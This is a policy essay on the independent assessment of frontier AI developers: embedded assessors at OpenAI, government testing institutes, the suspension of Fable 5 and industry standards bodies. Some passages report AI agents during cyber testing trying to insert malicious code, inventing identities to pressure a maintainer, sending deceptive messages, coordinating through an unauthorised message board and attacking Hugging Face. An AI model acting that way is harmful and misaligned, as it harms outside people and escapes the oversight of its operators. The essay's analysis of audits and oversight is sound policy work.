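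METR's agreement with OpenAI is deep but narrow in scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved versions of the model, training records and alerts from monitoring. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. But the assessment would not cover a problem in a different run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover monitoring.

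Transluce has only six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would also cover how evaluation results affect release decisions. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. By the usual definition, the assessments OpenAI has commissioned are therefore evaluations rather than an audit of the organisation.

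OpenAI replies that the field has no standards yet for embedded assessments, and says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro reports that the company also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. The programme may well satisfy the accord, but Altman's pledge was more demanding.

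Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that no truly independent investigation would give the company the final say on much of what assessors examine. That may be too strict for a voluntary scheme, since no company will let strangers look at everything. A well-defined question with good evidence can also be more useful than a broad one with poor evidence. OpenAI's power to approve individual assessors is harder to justify. A security check on people who will handle unreleased models is sensible, but an unrestricted veto could keep out a known critic. OpenAI could limit the veto by giving the assessor a written reason for each refusal and letting the assessor publish the number of refusals.

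OpenAI has not kept the pledge so far. An assessor who can talk only to approved staff, about one agreed subject, for a few weeks does not have the access an employee normally has. The work could still find important faults, and OpenAI could meet the pledge in a later phase.

### Why assessors need to talk to staff

Assessors can find answers in documents and logs, but employees often know which questions to ask. Von Arx says that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Boeing employees knew of the simulator test in which a pilot reacted too slowly, and an OpenAI team had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An outsider who had talked informally with either group might have learned of the problem.

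Anthropic tells its staff that they may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo, by contrast, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a complaint about a manager would probably not want the company to be told first.

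Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over inconvenient facts that aren't written down anywhere. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

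These rules look more worrying because a few weeks earlier, around the start of October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

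Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up.

OpenAI gives a different account. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). The company said publicly that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed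 to outside evaluators (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't judge which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and the people it dismisses will not always agree that they did. But the effect on the remaining staff may be much the same either way, because employees who don't know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal will be careful in all of them. A short written list of what staff may not tell an assessor, with permission to discuss everything else, would protect honest employees and make a real breach much easier for the company to prove.

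### An experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment on who should choose and pay auditors, a question usually argued from scandals such as Enron. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to commission regular environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment, the economists randomly selected about half of 473 factories and worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for them.

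For those factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians back-checked the auditors' work by repeating their measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), but repeat measurements put the true share at about 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from finding more honest people.

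Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The fall was modest, but the economists had changed only the audits, not the regulator or the pollution limits. The worst polluters cut the most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its heavier penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but the value of back-checks is fairly easy to see. If a second team rechecks one measurement in five at random, an auditor who fakes *n* measurements has a 0.8^*n* chance that none is rechecked, which is about 11 per cent for ten fakes.

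Frontier AI lacks several conditions that made the Gujarat experiment work. Dust has an agreed unit and a legal limit, and a technician can return to the same chimney to measure it again. A second AI assessor could rerun a sample of tests if the developer had kept the exact model version and settings, but couldn't recheck a judgement about safety culture in the same way. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do each other's work. Assigning today's AI assessors at random might send a specialist in biological weapons to examine agent monitoring, and limiting the draw to the right specialists might leave only one or two candidates.

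The pressure also comes from a different source, since Gujarat's auditors depended on factories for their fees, while METR depends on developers for access. Central payment would do little to change METR's dependence. The experiment is more directly relevant to Illinois, where from 2028 developers will choose and pay the auditors who carry out their yearly audits. A developer that dislikes one auditor's report can apparently hire another the next year. Gujarat's factories could also switch auditors, and the auditors seem to have known they could be replaced.

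### Paying for independence

METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a non-profit but very little compared with what the companies it examines spend. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its autumn review of agent transcripts, so $71 million would have covered about 142 days of that review alone.

The difference in staff is at least as large. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. Mother Jones reported that three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack with a total of six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Wang guessed that the 1,386 signatories of a petition on slowing AI development were 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier laboratories. If so, the laboratories employ roughly 14,000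 to 17,000 people, and the two six-person teams amount to fewer than one assessor per thousand employees.

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Refusing payment limits developers' financial influence over METR, and having its own money also helps it refuse bad terms. A smaller group that needs a developer's contract to pay its staff has much less room to bargain over redactions.

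A pooled levy would spread that advantage to other assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. By their figures, each company spends $19 billion to $100 billion, so it would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Two companies paying the highest amount would together contribute more in a year than METR's $71 million.

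The fund would address selection and payment together, as the Gujarat scheme did. But contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessor could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together. A compulsory levy would remove the option to stop paying, and New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. The state would still need to keep the companies from dominating the body that decides who qualifies as an assessor.

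Random assignment is a good way to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it needs more assessors than there are now. For now, a fund could assign assessors by expertise and choose at random which of their findings to recheck. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period so that they don't grow dependent on one company. But an assessor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and its replacement would have to start again.

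An assessor who wants to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to be agreeable this year, and cooling-off periods are meant to reduce that incentive. Under American law, an accounting firm generally may not audit a company for a year after a member of the audit team leaves to become one of the company's top finance executives. A similar rule for AI assessors would be easy to write, but it could deter researchers from taking the work, because developers are their main alternative employers. The fund might have to pay assessors during the waiting period. Assessors who used to work for a developer can also have a conflict of interest if they still own shares in it that they can't yet sell.

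Public money would free assessors from relying on the companies or on donors, who can lose interest. It would also make them depend on annual budgets and on politicians who may want a particular answer about a favoured company. Guaranteeing the funding for several years would reduce these risks, as would having it distributed by a body that ministers can't easily dismiss. Licensing and lower insurance premiums could increase demand for honest assessments, but they would not fund an investigation that no company wanted.

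A company can still refuse access to an assessor that is well funded and chosen by lot. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. A law could go further and give assessors a right of access for a fixed term, which a developer could end early only by showing a third party that the assessor had committed misconduct.

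## Testing by government institutes

Government testers have no such right either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Microsoft, for example, announced agreements with both institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI also had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law requiring tests before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

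AISI is part of the UK's science department. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. By November 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most of the year's debate used the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. A year ago that wording might have excluded loss of control, but the break-ins of summer 2026 have made that risk easier to demonstrate.

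Neither institute can stop a release. If AISI found that a new model could break into hospital networks, it could tell the developer, warn the rest of government and publish the finding, but the developer could still release the model. CAISI has slightly more leverage through federal purchasing. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, evaluate AI during procurement. A company could therefore lose government business after a bad result.

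Reviews by government institutes can be useful even when they carry no consequences. Developers have fixed problems the institutes found, and a warning can help a hospital prepare even if the release goes ahead. Hatheway's argument that such reviews are not meaningful oversight is therefore too harsh, though advice works best on companies that were already inclined to take it.

The institutes can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download and run them. CAISI has published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with UK AISI on a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3. UK AISI reports that Kimi K3's cyber capabilities trail those of the leading American models. These tests help governments judge how soon dangerous abilities will be freely available, but if a test finds such abilities, the model can't be recalled because people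 already have copies.

### AISI's July tests

AISI ran a routine cyber evaluation of agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had live internet access and fewer safeguards than usual. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. A human maintainer rejected the code. Agents also tried to send deceptive messages to real people.

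AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems, halted the evaluation and contained the incident within about an hour, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. AISI found no resulting harm. It published an account on 4 August, a week after the last run, and changed its testing procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

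Agents misbehaved in about 8 per cent of the runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be roughly 5 to 14 per cent. But some agents left instructions for others working on the same challenge, so one bad run could have led to another, and the real uncertainty is probably wider. Anthropic pointed out that AISI had deliberately removed many of the protections included in Anthropic's commercial products. That is a good reason not to apply the 8 per cent figure to ordinary customers, but a weaker reason to ignore the result, because developers also test models without safeguards, and a thief could run a stolen model without them.

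The incident also reflects badly on AISI. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face four days before the runs began, so AISI had recent warning of what agents in a cyber test might do if they could reach the internet. Its containment still failed, although its monitoring worked. American state laws and the EU's AI Act place their main duties on developers and would not obviously cover a government institute that runs the same models under the same dangerous conditions.

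### Approval without a published standard

The United States briefly tried something closer to a power to stop releases in June 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

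Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they shared it with other trusted partners. Officials would help pick the partners to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A water company, for example, might use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its systems before attackers could use it to find them. The order did not name CAISI, although it required the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST. It also stated that its section on testing did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

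Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

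The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so this account comes from Anthropic, the company that lost the business. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. It said the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

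Fable 5 went through voluntary testing before launch. The US government, AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. After launch, the company learned that a much narrower jailbreak could be enough to force a withdrawal. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

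Anthropic restored access on 1 July as part of an agreement, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The suspension had lasted 19 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seems to have faced a milder restriction. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that OpenAI appeared to be limiting the model to a few American companies at the government's request.

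Ball argues that the supposedly voluntary order had created a licensing system in practice, and that nobody knew how to get a licence, including the officials in charge. Without a standard, he expected them to refuse every request for a general release. He also doubted that a standard would be public, since the testing was classified, or that it would last, because one written in June might be irrelevant by September. (Ball states that his post is not an OpenAI view, official or otherwise, but OpenAI was one of the companies affected.)

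He is right about the missing standard. The classified threshold wasn't due until 1 August, seven weeks after the directive, so developers couldn't yet have known it, even privately. His claim about the order is weaker. The directive used export controls, and the order expressly left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so the government could probably have acted against Fable 5 even if Trump had never signed the order. The return of Fable 5 after 19 days also suggests that officials would sometimes give approval, even if a developer had to negotiate to find out when.

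Delay is expensive because, as Ball points out, developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, 19 days is about 16 per cent of it. He adds that developers learn how to improve safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use their models, and that restricting the best models to a few favoured companies concentrates power. The concentration of power may be the most serious concern, because the government would help choose the companies and would also use the models.

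The security case for acting was still fairly strong. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials who hear about one bypass can't immediately tell how far it extends or who else has it, and they may have intelligence they can't share. A company can recover from a suspension more easily than a hospital can recover from the theft of its records. Ball accepts that the dangers are real and that some administration officials and allies had spent the previous year playing them down.

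These arguments support a short emergency suspension more than the one Anthropic describes. The ban on foreign nationals would not have stopped an American criminal, but it did apply to foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have been repairing the safeguards. It also left companies with the awkward task of checking users' nationality, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to consider. And if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 alone achieved little. An emergency power would be easier to defend if any suspension expired after a couple of weeks unless officials told the company the specific reason for it, in confidence if necessary, and what would end it.

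The episode may also make voluntary testing harder. A developer that submits a model for testing knows that another part of the same government can use the findings to take the product off the market. That risk might make a company more careful before launch, or less willing to share its models.

### What a government tester has and lacks

A government can use secret knowledge of weapons and attacks that a private group can't. A tester with access to intelligence could check whether a model helps with the step that has held terrorists back, while a non-profit would have to guess which step that was. In the United States, however, CAISI has less of this advantage than the government as a whole, because its official role covers unclassified evaluations and the June order gave the classified work to other agencies. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American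 think tank, writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that CAISI would still need security clearances, secure computing and working arrangements with the agencies that hold the secrets.

State institutes also don't need developers' fees to pay their staff. They do need developers' cooperation, as METR does. CAISI also has to act as the AI industry's main contact in government and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. A CAISI official could reasonably wonder whether the job includes publishing a harsh report on an American model.

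Public accountability depends on institutes publishing some of their work. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. That is slightly overstated, because the centre has since issued guidance under its new name on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, though the guidance doesn't report how any particular American model performed. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, fears that treating model safety as a national security matter will encourage secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

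CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If it spent all of that on the five developers it has agreements with, it would have $2 million for each and nothing for its other work, such as standards and the study of Chinese models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-assurance audit of one developer would cost several million dollars a year. In six months, METR raised commitments worth seven times CAISI's annual budget.

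In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that CAISI needed more resources and that the experts it wanted could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill to make the centre permanent would double its budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment to provide that much because nobody yet knew the right figure. He could have made this uncertainty less of an obstacle by tying part of the increase to the number of completed evaluations.

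CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns left within days of his appointment. The White House removed him after realising he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Ball adds that staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring's security crisis and could not even communicate with other agencies.

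Few people outside the developers know how to test frontier models, so CAISI would have very few candidates if it excluded developers' former employees. Hiring them raises a fair concern about conflicts of interest, but rules that keep officials out of decisions about their old employer would deal with most of the problem.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House will soften or suppress findings to suit technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for reports that nobody trusted. A fixed term for the director and a deadline for publishing results would offer some protection against interference.

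Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role government testing has when developers are setting up internal evaluators and hiring outside ones. At its present size, CAISI should probably have a narrow role. It could concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, where the state knows things nobody else does, and leave most reviews of company monitoring to embedded assessors. AISI can take on a broader role, and its published account of its own failed test gives people some reason to believe its other findings.

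### OpenAI's adviser and Anthropic's gatekeeper

OpenAI published a plan for federal testing on June 2, and Anthropic published one on June 10. The companies disagree about what should happen when a model does badly.

| Arrangement | Is testing compulsory? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI now | No | No |
| The June executive order | No | No |
| OpenAI's plan | Yes, for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready | No |
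| Anthropic's plan | Yes | Yes, and it can also reverse one |

Under OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan reproduces and annotates, CAISI would evaluate a model's capabilities and safeguards before public release and recommend improvements. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because of staff shortages, the developer could release it without penalty.

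Khan objects that this rule would make testing weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose five developers each release a covered model every two months, or 30 a year, and a CAISI team needs six weeks to test one. Two teams could test about 17, and the other 13 would be released untested. She suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late, which would keep some pressure on the agency without letting developers benefit from its lack of staff.

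Khan's broader criticism is that OpenAI specifies the duties much more fully than the institutions that would check whether they were met. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out the methods with the companies whose models it will test. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but wants it to keep the final say over the methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them. Otherwise, a company could help write a test that its next model was sure to pass.

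The timing could make this worse. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in one vote, but the measuring methods might take years to develop. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure as a precedent. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. If Congress overrode SB 53 first, developers could spend a similar period without the old duties or working new ones. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was operating.

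Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to have CAISI certify private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government could test them directly. Companies would then no longer pay their own examiners. Direct testing looked more attractive in June, before CAISI lost another director and its staff began reporting to the White House. Using both government and private testers would cost more but reduce reliance on either.

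Anthropic's plan would give the government more power, with a testing system modelled on the FAA's. Officials could block a model that failed or reverse its release. Two days after publishing the plan, Anthropic lost Fable 5 to a government order. Anthropic complained that the order was not transparent, fair or based on technical facts, which was consistent with the plan because it had asked for a legal process that was all three.

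Khan's criticism of the missing measurements applies even more strongly to Anthropic's plan. An adviser can use a rough test because the developer can dispute the result and release the model anyway, but an official who blocks a model needs a threshold that will survive a legal challenge, which a classified or improvised one may not. Officials with the power to stop something also may not use it well, as when the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. A reasonable compromise would let CAISI delay a release for a few weeks if it could demonstrate a specific failure. The power could initially cover cyberattack tests, which are the most advanced.

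A check before public release would still have missed an attack that happened during testing, such as the one on Hugging Face. The regular outside assessments in OpenAI's blueprint are more relevant because they would cover powerful models in internal use, and the monitoring around them, without waiting for a release. But CAISI would first have to write the standards and certify the assessors.

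## Standards bodies run by the industry

CAISI has not written those standards yet, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body that would write its own. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs and pays for to set and enforce rules for its members. American stockbrokers, power companies and horse racing have such bodies. How well they work depends a good deal on whether a public authority supervises them and what powers it has.

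Suppose the members of a standards body agree that any model able to break into servers must run on isolated machines, but let a manager waive the rule. Without a public supervisor, the waiver lasts as long as the members want it, and a company that dislikes the rule can leave the body. A supervisor whose approval is required can reject the rule, but the members may submit a similar one. If the supervisor can also rewrite rules and punish members, it can remove the waiver and fine a developer that keeps using it.

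*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes two kinds of supervision. The federal energy regulator can order the body that writes reliability rules for the electricity grid to propose a rule on a given subject, but can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator.

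### A Standards Authority without a supervisor

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required for releasing a model in the United States. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis wanted federal supervision but expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing.

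Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

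The three companies decided to go ahead without the government. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, there is no public sign that it has started work.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice. Members of the working group disagree about whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some want it to because they think CAISI has too few resources to test them thoroughly.

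Much of this would be useful even without a supervisor. For example, a few engineers from rival companies could probably agree within weeks on how much a model can change before an old audit finding should no longer apply. Common guidelines for incident reports would also make companies easier to compare.

Nobody has said how SAFA would enforce any of it. Under Hassabis's proposal, a developer that refused testing would eventually have lost access to the American market. As far as the reports show, SAFA could at most expel a member, which could then keep selling its models. Expulsion might still hurt if insurers and large customers required membership, but there is no sign yet that they will.

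SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models are unlikely to be in the first round, but the standards could cover them later if their models become capable enough. Thomas would leave the decision about where to draw the line to a public supervisor, since existing members have an interest in the outcome. Leaving out a strong competitor would weaken the standards, but including dozens of small companies would burden them with costs that Google could easily afford.

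Some of the reported candidates for leadership have good credentials but awkward ties. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is a possible scientific adviser, although SAFA would set the qualifications that METR and its competitors have to meet. Another is Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to 李, the organisers had not formally approached everyone on the list.

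### The four layers of the White House Accord

The companies made a more definite promise to President Trump on 29 September, when he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers, each meant to catch failures in the ones before it. The Standard reports that on 3 December, after officials met the companies, the White House announced dates for some of the work.

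| Layer | What each company promised | Date set on 3 December | What would clearly break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Announcing no process, or having no standards |
| Internal checking team | To find out whether the controls work and whether staff are fixing problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Having no team |
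| External auditor | To have an outsider assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Hiring nobody |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee both sets of reports and see that problems get fixed | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 | Perhaps only having no committee |

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach fit the last category fairly well.

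The deadlines are in an odd order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have nothing to audit against. The board committee must review compliance by the same day the standards are due. Even a limited (AAL-1) audit takes weeks to a few months, so most committees will probably have little more than management's own account to review. Still, a quick first meeting does no harm if the directors ask for a proper audit and meet again when they have it.

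### What would count as a breach

The accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require anyone to publish their reports, according to the National Law Review. It also doesn't say what the board committee must do about a serious finding. A company could hire a friendly firm for a two-week review of one product, keep the report secret and still meet the accord's literal terms. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

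The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more hopeful, arguing that public promises could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punish a company that breaks them. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which can include false public statements that matter to customers. If a developer falsely announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls, the FTC would have a fairly good case. It would have a poor case against a company whose controls were real but weaker than most experts would like, because the accord only requires controls to be "robust", and Cato itself asks who would decide what that means.

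The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement either. It first obtains an order against the company, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed in 2011 to settle charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it accepted a $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order. Eight years is too long to wait for a developer to repair its monitoring.

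Politics may affect enforcement more than the law does. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so the FTC is unlikely to sue a signatory if the White House objects. States are freer to act, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. Any company that announces new controls in December will give state lawyers more statements to check.

Cato also approves of letting developers choose their own auditors without government licences. The Gujarat experiment gives reason to doubt this approach, because auditors there were far more truthful under rules that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. A new company that never signed the accord has also made no commitments under it.

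### How FINRA polices brokers

Brokers obey FINRA because American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and because FINRA can fine or suspend a member, or bar an individual from the business. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also punish brokers directly, so FINRA has a reason to act first.

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so outsiders can study how well self-regulation works. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs over misconduct found work at another firm within a year. FINRA's system therefore identifies a good deal of misconduct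 but leaves many of the people responsible in the business. The study can't show whether a government agency would have done better, because there is no comparable group of brokers without a self-regulator.

FINRA also missed some very large frauds. In 2009, a committee of its board found that FINRA had received credible warnings from several sources, starting in 2003, about the certificates of deposit that the financier Allen Stanford used to defraud investors of billions of dollars. The SEC did not sue him until 2009, although its staff had suspected him for years. A second regulator is less useful if both look at the same documents and each assumes the other is handling the problem.

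The US Constitution limits the government's freedom to let private bodies wield public power. In 2024, a federal appeals court held on that basis that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A similar body for AI would presumably need a government agency to confirm its most severe penalties, so it could not be much faster than the agency in the most serious cases.

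### How the nuclear operators police each other

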